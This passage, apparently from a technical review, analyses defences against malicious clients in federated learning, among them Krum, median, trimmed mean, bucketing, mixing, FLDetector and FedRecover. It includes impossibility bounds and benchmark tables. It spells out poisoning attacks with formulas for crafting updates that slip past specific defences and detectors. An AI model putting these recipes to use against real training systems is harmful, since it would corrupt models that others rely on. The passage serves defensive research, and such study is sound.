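| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Bucketing | 52.1 | 26.4 | 41.1 | 24.2 |

On CIFAR-10, Krum beats the plain average by 8 points on i.i.d. data but loses to it by 7 on heterogeneous data. The median and trimmed mean still beat the plain average on the heterogeneous data, so moderate heterogeneity doesn't make every rule that assumes similar client data worse than plain averaging.

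The MNIST columns are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used 24 attackers among 50 clients, one more than Krum's guarantee allows. With that many attackers, trimmed mean should drop the 24 highest and 24 lowest values, leaving two whose average is the median. But trimmed mean and median score 19 points apart on i.i.d. data, so the benchmark almost certainly trimmed too few values. Trimmed mean's score of 39.8 on heterogeneous data, 7 points below no defence, is therefore weak evidence of how the rule performs when set correctly.

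### Bucketing and mixing

The last row of the table covers an attempted fix, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi propose in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages within each bucket, and then applies Krum or another robust rule to the averages.

Averaging $S$ clients per bucket reduces the variance between honest buckets to roughly $1/S$ of the variance between honest clients, so the honest inputs cluster as the robust rule assumes. But one malicious client can corrupt a whole bucket, so the malicious fraction may grow by a factor of $S$. For bucketing with Krum, Zhang and colleagues give the condition $2f+2<n/S$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers. With 50 clients, this lowers the number of attackers Krum can tolerate from 23 to 11 with buckets of two,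 and to 3 with buckets of five.

This probably explains much of bucketing's poor results in the benchmark. With 24 attackers among 50 clients on MNIST, and apparently 4 among 20 on CIFAR-10, no bucket size of two or more meets the condition, so the benchmark tested bucketing outside the range its designers claim for it. But operators could easily make the same mistake, because they don't know how many attackers they have.

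Allouah et al. proposed nearest-neighbour mixing in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself, before applying a robust rule. Unlike bucketing, this is deterministic and does not reduce the number of vectors.

Suppose 20 honest clients each send a value for one parameter. Twelve send 0 and eight send 5, so the mean is 2 but the median is 0. If the values are randomly grouped into buckets of two and averaged, the median of the ten bucket averages is 2.5 in about 92 per cent of shuffles. Mixing with $f=2$ replaces each client's value with the average of the 18 values nearest to it, including its own. A client that sent 0 gets the average of twelve zeros and six fives, which is 1.67. A client that sent 5 gets the average of eight fives and ten zeros, which is 2.22. The median of the mixed values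 is 1.67. Both repairs bring the median much closer to the mean of 2.

The theory behind mixing measures a rule by a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. For any set $\mathcal{H}$ of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, with updates $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the output $\hat{x}$ must satisfy

$$\lVert \hat{x}-\bar{x} \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert x_i-\bar{x} \rVert^2$$

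The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates, so a rule with a fixed $\kappa$ has only a weak guarantee when the spread is large.

The best possible coefficient is $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for 50 clients and 10 attackers. For a slightly altered Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* proves a coefficient of

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

which is 8 in the same case. Even with no attackers it is 6, whereas the best possible value is 0. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows that a similar alteration raises the number of attackers the rule can tolerate to just under half, but with 50 clients this means only 24 instead of 23. It does nothing about the dependence on spread. Research on this family of rules continues, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) returns to Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several low-scoring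 updates instead of using one.

Mixing makes the coefficient proportional to $f/n$ for several rules, so the penalty shrinks to zero as the fraction of attackers does. With $f=0$, every client's neighbourhood contains all the clients, so every mixed update equals the plain average and any sensible rule returns it. Mixing helps trimmed mean less, because its coefficient is already proportional to $f/n$. In the example with 20 clients, trimming two values from each end gives 1.875 both before and after mixing.

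### A limit for every rule

No repair of this kind can work for arbitrarily different clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe how much honest clients differ with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the loss of honest client $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}$ for the average loss of all the honest clients $\mathcal{H}$. For every possible model $\theta$,

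$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(\theta)\rVert^2$$

$G$ limits how much honest gradients may disagree when their average is zero, and $B$ limits how quickly that disagreement may grow with the average's length. If $G$ is negligible, a typical honest gradient may differ from the average by up to the average's own length when $B=1$, and by up to twice that length when $B=2$.

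Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below this limit, the remaining error is at least proportional to $G^2 f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. Earlier theory assumed $B=0$, which gives the familiar limit of one half.

| $B$ | Malicious fraction must be below | Most attackers among 50 clients | Multiplier of $G^2$ with 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
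| 0 | 1/2 | 24 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 16 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 4 | No finite guarantee |

A simplified version of the proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose $f$ clients send gradients that pull the parameter towards 0, another $f$ pull it equally hard towards some distant value $z$, and the remaining $n-2f$ always send a zero gradient. One of the two pulling groups is malicious. The honest clients' optimum is $z$ if the malicious group is the one pulling towards 0, and 0 otherwise. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which optimum is correct.

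Heterogeneity decides whether the indifferent clients and one pulling group can all be honest. Take the group that pulls towards $z$, with gradient $\theta-z$. Over the $n-f$ honest clients, the average gradient is $\frac{f}{n-f}(\theta-z)$ and the average squared gradient is $\frac{f}{n-f}(\theta-z)^2$. With $G=0$, the condition on disagreement says that the average square may be at most $1+B^2$ times the square of the average. This gives

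$$\frac{n-f}{f}\le 1+B^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{f}{n}\ge\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Once the malicious fraction reaches the limit, the ambiguous case is possible for any $z$, however far away, so the attacker can make the error arbitrarily large. The full proof uses nearly indifferent clients instead of fully indifferent ones because the theorem requires strongly convex losses.

The guarantees for existing rules can fall short of the theoretical limit. Allouah and colleagues prove that training converges to a bounded error if $\kappa B^2<1$ and each honest client sends its exact gradient in every round. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, Krum has a $\kappa$ of 8 and meets this condition only for $B$ below about 0.35, while the impossibility result allows values up to 1.73. Mixing narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The convergence proof also doesn't cover FedAvg's local steps, whereas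 the impossibility result applies to any algorithm.

Their MNIST experiment can be compared with Khan and colleagues' result on the same digits. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients, and the server trained a simple linear classifier using mixing followed by trimmed mean, Krum, the median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, which means they coped with three attackers (23 per cent) but not four (29 per cent). MNIST is therefore an easy dataset for a defence only when the images are split so that honest clients hold similar data.

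The limit describes the worst case, so a defence may do better in a particular test. In another experiment, with three attackers and seven honest clients holding one data point each, trimmed mean with mixing still learned a linear regression under four different attacks. If a defence withstands a larger fraction of attackers than $1/(2+B^2)$ in an experiment, the data or the attack was milder than the worst that $B$ allows, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

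For any malicious fraction $\delta$ up to one half, heterogeneity with $B\ge\sqrt{1/\delta-2}$ is enough to rule out a robustness guarantee. This threshold is 1.73 for the usual 20 per cent of malicious clients and 9.9 for 1 per cent. If the region $\Omega$ of configurations includes every way in which clients may differ, no aggregation rule that uses only the clients' messages can be robust throughout it. A claim of robustness when 20 per cent of clients are malicious must therefore come with a limit on how much the honest clients may differ.

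An operator would have trouble checking that second number. Allouah and colleagues estimated $G$ and $B$ for MNIST only with a heuristic, and they knew which clients were honest. A server in a real deployment doesn't know this, and attackers can distort any estimate it makes from the updates it receives. In the ambiguous case, the server lacks independent evidence of which group to believe, such as a small trusted dataset.

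## Attacks fitted to one aggregation rule

An experiment tests only existing attacks, whereas the impossibility result covers the worst that an attacker could send. Researchers usually design an attack against particular aggregation rules. Such an attack exploits one step in a rule's arithmetic, needs a certain share of clients to be malicious, and assumes that those clients can see certain information. Outside those conditions, it may have almost no effect, even on a server with no defence.

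### A shift small enough to hide

Early attacks sent values far from the honest average, and robust rules are best at removing such values. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a small shift can do more damage if the attacker repeats it in every parameter and every round. For each parameter $j$, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values, and every malicious client sends $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.

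The largest safe $z$ comes from a count of votes. Suppose $f$ of 50 clients are malicious. Their value becomes the median if they and the honest clients lying further out together make up a majority of 26, so the attacker needs $s = 26 - f$ honest clients beyond $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$. If the $50 - f$ honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution $\Phi$, this gives

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{50 - f - s}{50 - f} = \frac{24}{50 - f}$$

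The paper's first version, from February 2019, has $(n-s)/n$ on the right instead. For 24 malicious clients, this is 0.96, which gives $z = 1.75$. The denominator counts all 50 clients, although only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the malicious value. On average, only one of the 26 lies beyond $1.75\sigma_j$, and the attacker needs two. NeurIPS's reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues give the form with honest clients in the denominator.

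| Malicious clients among 50 | $\Phi(z)$ | Permitted $z$ | $z$ in the first version | Shift of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (48%) | 0.923 | 1.43 | 1.75 | $0.68\sigma$ |
| 10 (20%) | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.47 | $0.05\sigma$ |
| 5 (10%) | 0.533 | 0.08 | 0.20 | $0.01\sigma$ |

When 48 per cent of clients are malicious, the attacker needs only two honest clients with values further out than its own. At 10 per cent it needs 21 of the 45 honest clients, so its value has to sit almost in the middle of theirs, and the permitted shift is 17 times smaller. With two malicious clients the permitted shift is zero. Exceeding the permitted shift gains the attacker little against the median. If five malicious clients send enormous values, the median becomes the average of the 25th and 26th honest values, which is only about $0.14\sigma$ above the honest mean.

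Whether a shift this small matters depends on the task. Baruch and colleagues shifted every parameter on every client, with no defence in place. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered the best accuracy from 96.1 to 89.0 per cent on MNIST, but from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. They tried no smaller shift, so $0.25\sigma$ might still lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. The damage also scales with $\sigma$, and *A Little Is Enough* states in its conference abstract that the attack works only if the variance between clients' gradients is high enough.

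Baruch and colleagues didn't follow the formula in their main experiments. The maximum $z$ it gives for 12 malicious clients among 51 is about 0.36, but they used 1.5 on MNIST. They took 1.75 from the example with 48 per cent malicious clients and reduced it a little for safety. On CIFAR-10 they used $z = 1$ with 20 per cent malicious clients, and accuracy fell by 45 per cent with a variant of trimmed mean, 52 per cent with Bulyan and 66 per cent with Krum. (These must be shares of the original accuracy, which was below 60 per cent.) The attack can therefore do damage above the formula's limit, but we can learn little from these results about attacks that stay within it.

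Plain averaging did best in the same experiment, losing 28 per cent, because the honest majority dilutes a modest shift. Baruch and colleagues don't recommend it, since one client sending huge values would ruin it. They suggest that an attacker could reserve one client to do this.

Krum's weakness to this attack hardly depends on the number of attackers. If the noise is independent across $d$ parameters, the expected squared distance between two honest updates is $2d\sigma^2$, while that between a malicious and an honest update is $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. For $z$ below 1, the malicious update is on average closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, so Krum may select it even if the attacker controls only one client. In the CIFAR-10 tests at $z = 1$, 5 per cent malicious clients were enough to cut Krum's accuracy by a third. If an operator knows that at most 10 per cent of clients are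 malicious, the table above therefore gives reason to trust the median but not Krum.

### Attacks written for Krum and for trimmed mean

The attack that Khan and colleagues used against trimmed mean belongs to a family in which each attack targets a stated rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give the attacker this goal in each round:

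$$\max\; \mathbf{s}^{T}(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}')$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the model that the rule would produce without the attack, and $\mathbf{w}'$ is the model it produces under attack. The vector $\mathbf{s}$ holds $+1$ for each parameter that would have risen without the attack and $-1$ for each that would have fallen. The attacker pushes every parameter opposite to the way it would have moved, as far as the rule allows, so the solution depends on the rule.

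Against Krum, one malicious client sends $\mathbf{w}_t - \lambda\mathbf{s}$, where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the model it received, and the others send near copies. Of the $n-f-2$ neighbours in Krum's score, $f-1$ are accomplices at almost no distance, so only $n-2f-1$ honest updates count against the malicious one. Fang and colleagues prove that

$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{(n-2f-1)\,d}\;\min_i \sum_{l} D^2(\mathbf{w}_l,\mathbf{w}_i)} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\max_i D(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_t)$$

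where $D$ is the ordinary distance, $i$ runs over honest clients and $l$ over the $n-f-2$ honest neighbours of $i$. The attacker starts from this bound and halves $\lambda$ until Krum would pick its update. With the same independent noise as before, the first term is $1.63\sigma$ for 20 malicious clients among 100 and still $1.49\sigma$ for 10. Again, having fewer attackers barely helps Krum.

The attack on trimmed mean is simpler, and with full knowledge it is provably the best. If a parameter should rise, all $f$ malicious clients send values below the lowest honest one. The server trims $f$ values from each end, which removes every malicious value but also the $f$ highest honest ones, so the average of the rest is too low. For normally distributed honest values, the error is $0.42\sigma$ when 20 per cent of clients are malicious and $0.21\sigma$ when 10 per cent are. At 10 per cent, the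 shift permitted by *A Little Is Enough* survives the trimming but moves the result by only $0.01\sigma$, so an attack built to get past the filter can do little damage.

Fang and colleagues test one attacker that knows every client's data and local model, and another that knows only those of the clients it controls. The second attacker estimates the other clients' models from what its own clients would have sent honestly. Against trimmed mean, it sends values three to four standard deviations from the estimated mean, which are likely to be just outside the honest range. The table shows the share of test images that the final model gets wrong.

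| Data and model | Rule | No attack | Knows own clients only | Knows all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
| | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
| | Median | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| | Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Tissue images (CH-MNIST), ResNet-20 | Krum | 29% | 73% | 81% |
| | Trimmed mean | 17% | 69% | 69% |

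The attacker's knowledge makes little difference against Krum. Against trimmed mean, it more than doubles the error in one row of the results and has no effect in another, so a single dataset is not enough to predict how much it helps the attacker.

By default, these tests use 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and every client takes one gradient step in every round. The data are moderately uneven. The server knows exactly how many clients are malicious, which favours the defender, but the small datasets favour the attacker. CH-MNIST has 4,000 training images here, or 40 per client, and a breast cancer dataset has 455 examples, fewer than five per client. Such small samples make honest updates noisy and more spread out, which leaves more room for malicious updates among them. An attack can therefore benefit from its test setting, just as a defence can. The main results also leave out plain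 averaging, so they don't show how much of the damage an undefended server would have suffered.

### Attacks that need no knowledge of the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), put both approaches into one framework. The malicious update is the honest average plus a multiple of some harmful direction:

$$g = \bar{g} + \gamma\, p$$

In the rule-specific attacks, the attacker picks the $\gamma$ that drives the known rule's output furthest from the honest average. The two rule-agnostic attacks replace the rule with a limit on distance. Min-Max takes the largest $\gamma$ for which

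$$\max_{j}\lVert g-g_j\rVert \;\le\; \max_{j,k}\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert$$

so the malicious update is no further from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead, to the largest such sum for any honest update. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, both require the honest updates from the current round but not the aggregation rule.

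One option for $p$ is the negative standard deviation of each parameter, which makes the malicious update $\mu_j - \gamma\sigma_j$. This is *A Little Is Enough* with a different way of choosing the multiplier. If honest clients differ only by independent noise, the distance limit gives a $\gamma$ of about 1, whatever the share of attackers. With 10 per cent of clients malicious, this is 12 times the shift from the vote-counting formula. It moves the trimmed mean by about $0.13\sigma$, compared with $0.01\sigma$ for the formula and $0.21\sigma$ for the attack written for trimmed mean. An attacker who ignores the aggregation rule therefore does a little over half the damage here of one who uses it.

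The limit is looser when clients hold different data, because a few unusual honest clients increase the largest distance between honest updates. In the benchmark's MNIST runs with FedSGD, all the defences together average 87.2 per cent accuracy under Min-Max on i.i.d. data and 27.6 per cent on heterogeneous data. Without an attack, they average 96.9 and 93.7 per cent.

### Crossing attacks with other defences

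Zhang and colleagues ran each attack against all 17 defences, so most pairs combined an attack and a defence that nobody had designed for each other. Their software supports three training algorithms, but they evaluated two, FedSGD and FedOpt (configured to match FedAvg). This table gives the average accuracy across the defences with FedSGD for six of the eight untargeted attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, i.i.d. | MNIST, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, i.i.d. | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous |
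|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| Sign flipping | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |

The strongest attack is different in each column. From left to right, the strongest attacks are sign flipping, Min-Sum, Gaussian noise and the attack by Fang and colleagues. A team that tested a defence against only one of these attacks could report it as safe or broken, depending on the column.

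*A Little Is Enough* lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points on i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small $z$ from the original formula and conclude that the attack doesn't adapt to new datasets. But the formula depends on the numbers of clients and attackers, not on the dataset. It gives $z = 1.43$ for MNIST, where the benchmark apparently had 24 attackers among 50 clients, and $z = 0.16$ for CIFAR-10, where it apparently had 4 among 20. Baruch and colleagues also made 20 per cent of clients malicious on CIFAR-10 and reported severe damage, but they used $z = 1$, about six times as large. The different values of $z$ may be enough to explain the apparent contradiction, although the benchmark's ResNet-18 is also a much stronger model than the original small network.

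Gaussian noise can mislead in a similar way, because two different attacks share the name. Fang and colleagues used it as a control and drew the noise from a distribution fitted to the clients' own values, so it resembled honest training. It did no damage: Krum's error on MNIST with logistic regression was 13 per cent with noise and 14 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues drew the noise around zero, with a variance that the experimenter sets, and in their benchmark it is one of the strongest attacks.

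The averages over 17 defences can themselves mislead, because a crude attack ranks high if it breaks the weaker defences, even if the stronger ones stop it. An operator runs only one defence and needs to know the lowest accuracy that defence yields under any attack, which an average does not show.

The training algorithm also changes the ranking of attacks. Zhang and colleagues write that all untargeted attacks do more harm under FedSGD than under FedOpt, which is true on average over their settings but not in every one. On i.i.d. MNIST data, *A Little Is Enough* reduces average accuracy to 53.1 per cent under FedOpt but only to 88.7 per cent under FedSGD. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, the attack by Fang and colleagues reduces it to 29.1 per cent under FedSGD and 54.8 per cent under FedOpt.

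A defence's stated purpose is also a poor predictor of its results. FLAME, which groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise, was designed to stop backdoors, yet it is among the four best defences against untargeted attacks. The others are the median, FLTrust and DnC, a filter by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that discards updates lying far out along the direction of greatest variation. Krum and Bulyan were designed to stop untargeted attacks, yet on MNIST they cut the average attack success rate of seven data-poisoning and backdoor attacks from 77 per cent under plain averaging to 29 and 28 per cent respectively.

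The advantages of DnC and FLAME over plain averaging shrink when clients' data differ. On i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD, DnC averages 75.2 per cent accuracy and FLAME 74.6, compared with 57.4 for plain averaging. On the heterogeneous split, DnC averages 52.3 per cent and FLAME 51.7, compared with 51.1 for plain averaging.

### Poisoning a small part of the model

A more recent method tries to make attacks less dependent on the rule. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, observe that most attacks alter every parameter, although a few parameters do much of a network's work. Their method wraps an existing attack in three steps:

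1. The attacker chooses a thin path through the network, the "pill", with one neuron or channel per layer until the last two layers, which get one per class. It starts at a random neuron and moves in each layer to the neuron with the largest total weight from the path so far.
2. It runs the existing attack but keeps only the changes to the pill.
3. It places the pill in an estimate of an honest update, pushes the weights that connect it to the rest of the network towards zero, and rescales both parts so that distance and cosine similarity look normal.

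Guo and colleagues apply this to four attacks (sign flipping, Min-Max, and the attacks by Fang and colleagues on Krum and on trimmed mean) and test them against eight defensive aggregation rules and the undefended average. The table gives error rates on i.i.d. data, without and then with the pill.

| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
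| Sign flipping | 94.3 → 66.7% | 11.4 → 11.5% | 10.8 → 76.4% | 13.6 → 52.3% |
| Attack on trimmed mean | 24.3 → 61.8% | 10.9 → 57.6% | 13.9 → 63.8% | 17.4 → 45.3% |
| Attack on Krum | 11.6 → 73.5% | 10.9 → 15.5% | 18.9 → 71.5% | 17.2 → 57.8% |

The first number in each cell shows how poorly the original attacks work against aggregation rules they were not fitted to. The attack on Krum raises the undefended server's error by less than one point. If only the original attacks were tested, FLTrust and Multi-Krum would appear nearly immune to sign flipping. Adding the pill to sign flipping raises Multi-Krum's error sevenfold. FLTrust still withstands this combination, but fails when the pill is combined with the attack on trimmed mean.

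The pill doesn't always make an attack stronger. When the attack written for trimmed mean is used against trimmed mean, adding the pill raises the error from 17.9 to 21.9 per cent on i.i.d. data but lowers it slightly, from 23.8 to 22.3 per cent, on heterogeneous data. An attack can also work well without the pill against a defence it wasn't written for. The attack on Krum raises the error of FLDetector, which compares each client's updates over time, to 78.6 per cent, four times its effect on Multi-Krum.

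Guo and colleagues use three datasets, one fewer than Fang and colleagues, though they cover more aggregation rules, both i.i.d. and heterogeneous data, and settings they describe as cross-silo and cross-device. But the pill is also fitted to particular defences. Its last step hides the update from those that measure distance or cosine similarity, so a defence that measures something else might still detect it.

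### What the attacker has to know

Several attacks nominally need only the malicious clients' own data, but even this can be a strong assumption. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that Baruch and colleagues never say whether the 12 malicious clients in their experiments could see the others' updates. This matters more when there are fewer attackers. Five clients who estimate the honest mean from their own five values have a typical error of $0.45\sigma$, five times the shift that the formula permits them. With 24 clients, the error is $0.20\sigma$, much smaller than the permitted shift of $1.43\sigma$.

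The malicious clients must also cooperate. In *A Little Is Enough* and in the limited-knowledge attacks by Fang and colleagues, they pool their values to estimate the honest average. In the pill, they can also pool data and computing power for extra training. XFED (April 2026) instead uses attackers who do not coordinate. They cannot make the estimates above, because each has only its own update and cannot tell from it how much clients differ.

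If Krum fails against an attack written for Krum, good results against other attacks don't undo that failure, but it applies only to attackers who know at least as much as the one in the test. Trimmed mean's 52 per cent error on MNIST with logistic regression is enough to rule out trimmed mean for a system in which the attacker can read every client's model. Where the attacker can read only its own, the demonstrated error is 23 per cent, and a better attack with the same knowledge might raise it.

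A defence's survival of an attack is weaker evidence, even when the attack was strong against something else. Fang and colleagues tried a defence in which the server removes the updates that most increase the loss on a validation set before it applies its usual rule. It stopped their attack on trimmed mean effectively, but their attack on Krum still got through. A paper that tested only the trimmed mean attack could have presented the defence as a solution.

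## FLDetector and FedRecover: defences that need every client's history

The aggregation rules covered so far compare clients with one another within a single round. A server that stores updates can also compare each client's update with that client's earlier ones. FLDetector does this to find malicious clients during training, and FedRecover uses the stored updates afterwards to rebuild a poisoned model. Both need clients that take part in round after round, and both rely on the same estimate of how a client's gradient changes when the global model changes.

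### Predicting a client's next update

When the model moves from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the gradient of a client's loss over all its data changes by exactly $H(w_t - w_{t-1})$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, averaged along the line between the two models. The server can't compute $H$ without the client's data, but it can estimate $H$ from past changes in the model and the gradient. With one parameter, if the model moved by 0.1 and the gradient rose by 0.2, the average second derivative, or curvature, is 2. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, does this for many parameters. It fits a few recent pairs of model change and gradient change, and assumes the same curvature in all the directions those pairs don't cover.

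Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, turn this estimate into a detector with four steps:

1. The server predicts each client's update from its previous one, $\hat g_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + \hat H_t (w_t - w_{t-1})$, with one matrix $\hat H_t$ for all clients.
2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update that arrives.
3. It combines each client's distances over the last several rounds into a suspicion score.
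4. It checks whether the scores form separate groups. If they do, it removes the group with the higher average and restarts training.

FLDetector is designed to protect federations with more malicious clients than an aggregation rule can withstand. The server removes the clients it detects as malicious, then applies an existing robust rule to the rest. The released code covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST. The review by Khan and colleagues lists Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST. It also lists FedSGD and a single attack, the one by Fang and colleagues on trimmed mean.

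For example, if a model's only parameter falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and the server's curvature estimate is 2, the server predicts that every gradient will fall by 0.2.

| Client | Last update | Prediction | New update | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, true curvature 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Honest, true curvature 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Malicious, erratic | −3.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 | 0.8 |
| Malicious, steady | −3.0 | −3.2 | −3.1 | 0.1 |

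The score measures consistency over time, so the erratic attacker stands out. But harmful updates can also be consistent, so the steady attacker scores better than an honest client whose data differ from the others'. Honest clients also have some prediction error because they usually compute gradients on small random batches.

### Perfect detection on two datasets, none on a third

In their 2025 re-tests, Khan and colleagues added a little noise to the images or labels to make the tasks harder. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector flagged every attacker and no honest clients, with both FedSGD and FedAvg. On FEMNIST, it flagged no clients at all. This would be expected if the scores formed a single group, since the server would then remove no one.

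Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to honest updates on FEMNIST lying further apart, which gives malicious ones room to blend in. This fits the second row of the example. When clients' data differ, a shared curvature estimate is wrong by a different amount for each client, so honest scores spread out. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because FEMNIST also has 62 classes instead of 10, and the re-test used 300 clients instead of 100. Khan and colleagues also relied on the original paper for results without noise, so they can't rule out that the noise or their own implementation contributed to the failure.

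*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) provides some independent support. It reports that FLDetector often fails to identify attackers, including in backdoor tests, and also attributes this to heterogeneous data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which detectors flag honest clients.

### An attack on the prediction itself

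Khan and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that works like the steady attacker in the table. Each malicious client computes the server's prediction for it and adds a small perturbation:

$$g_t^k = g_{t-1}^k + \hat H_t (w_t - w_{t-1}) + P, \qquad \lVert P \rVert = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert \hat g_t^{\,j} - g_t^{\,j} \rVert$$

The perturbation $P$ has the same length as the average prediction error over $N$ clients, so the attacker's error looks ordinary. The next prediction starts from this malicious update, so the perturbations add up. If $P$ keeps the same direction and length for 50 rounds, the update ends up 50 average errors away from where it would otherwise have been, even though the error in each round looks ordinary.

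The table gives the results with 20 per cent of clients malicious.

| Dataset | FedSGD: attackers missed | FedSGD: honest clients removed | FedAvg: attackers missed | FedAvg: honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on 32 combinations of dataset, training algorithm and share of malicious clients (5 to 20 per cent). They write that FLDetector missed some attackers in all but one combination, but their table appears to show two exceptions, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, at 5 and 10 per cent malicious. FLDetector caught no attackers in 20 of the 32 combinations.

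Removing honest clients makes matters worse. If the server misses a share $\beta$ of the $f$ attackers and wrongly removes a share $\alpha$ of the $n-f$ honest clients, the malicious fraction afterwards is

$$\frac{\beta f}{\beta f + (1-\alpha)(n-f)}$$

Detection lowers the malicious fraction only if $\alpha + \beta < 1$. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20 attackers among 100 clients, the server removes 36 honest clients and no attackers, so the malicious fraction rises from 20 to 31 per cent. Across the 32 combinations, detection lowers the malicious fraction in 10, leaves it unchanged in 9 and raises it in 13.

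FLDetector does best here on CIFAR-10, which is a much harder task than MNIST, so task difficulty can't be the whole explanation for its failures. The attack also requires a lot of knowledge, since the attacker must know the honest clients' prediction errors and the server's curvature estimate. Khan and colleagues report only which clients escape detection, not how much the undetected updates lower the model's accuracy. Their results show that attackers can easily manipulate FLDetector's scores, but not that they can do so while seriously damaging the model.

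### Rebuilding a poisoned model

Even a good detector needs several rounds of evidence, and by then the model may already be poisoned. The server doesn't know when the attack began, so it can't just return to an earlier clean model. It can remove the attackers and retrain from scratch, but the remaining clients then have to repeat all their work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the server instead replay the training and estimate most of the clients' updates itself.

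During the original training, the server stores the model $\bar w_t$ and each client's update $\bar g_t^k$ for every round. In the replay, it has a different model $\hat w_t$ in round $t$, because the attackers are gone, and it estimates what client $k$ would have sent:

$$\hat g_t^k = \bar g_t^k + \tilde H_t^k(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

FLDetector compares two successive rounds of one training run, whereas FedRecover compares the same round in two runs. FedRecover also gives each client its own curvature estimate. When Cao and colleagues tried FLDetector's shared estimate for recovery, accuracy could fall almost to the level of random guessing.

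The estimation errors build up, so the server asks clients for exact updates on four occasions: in the first $T_w$ rounds, in every $T_c$-th round after that, in the last $T_f$ rounds, and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. Leaving out the last case, the number of exact rounds in a training run of $T$ rounds is about

$$T_w + \frac{T - T_w - T_f}{T_c} + T_f$$

With the default values of 20, 10 and 5 and the 2,000 rounds used for MNIST, this is about 222 rounds, or 11 per cent. That agrees with the roughly 88 per cent savings that Cao and colleagues report.

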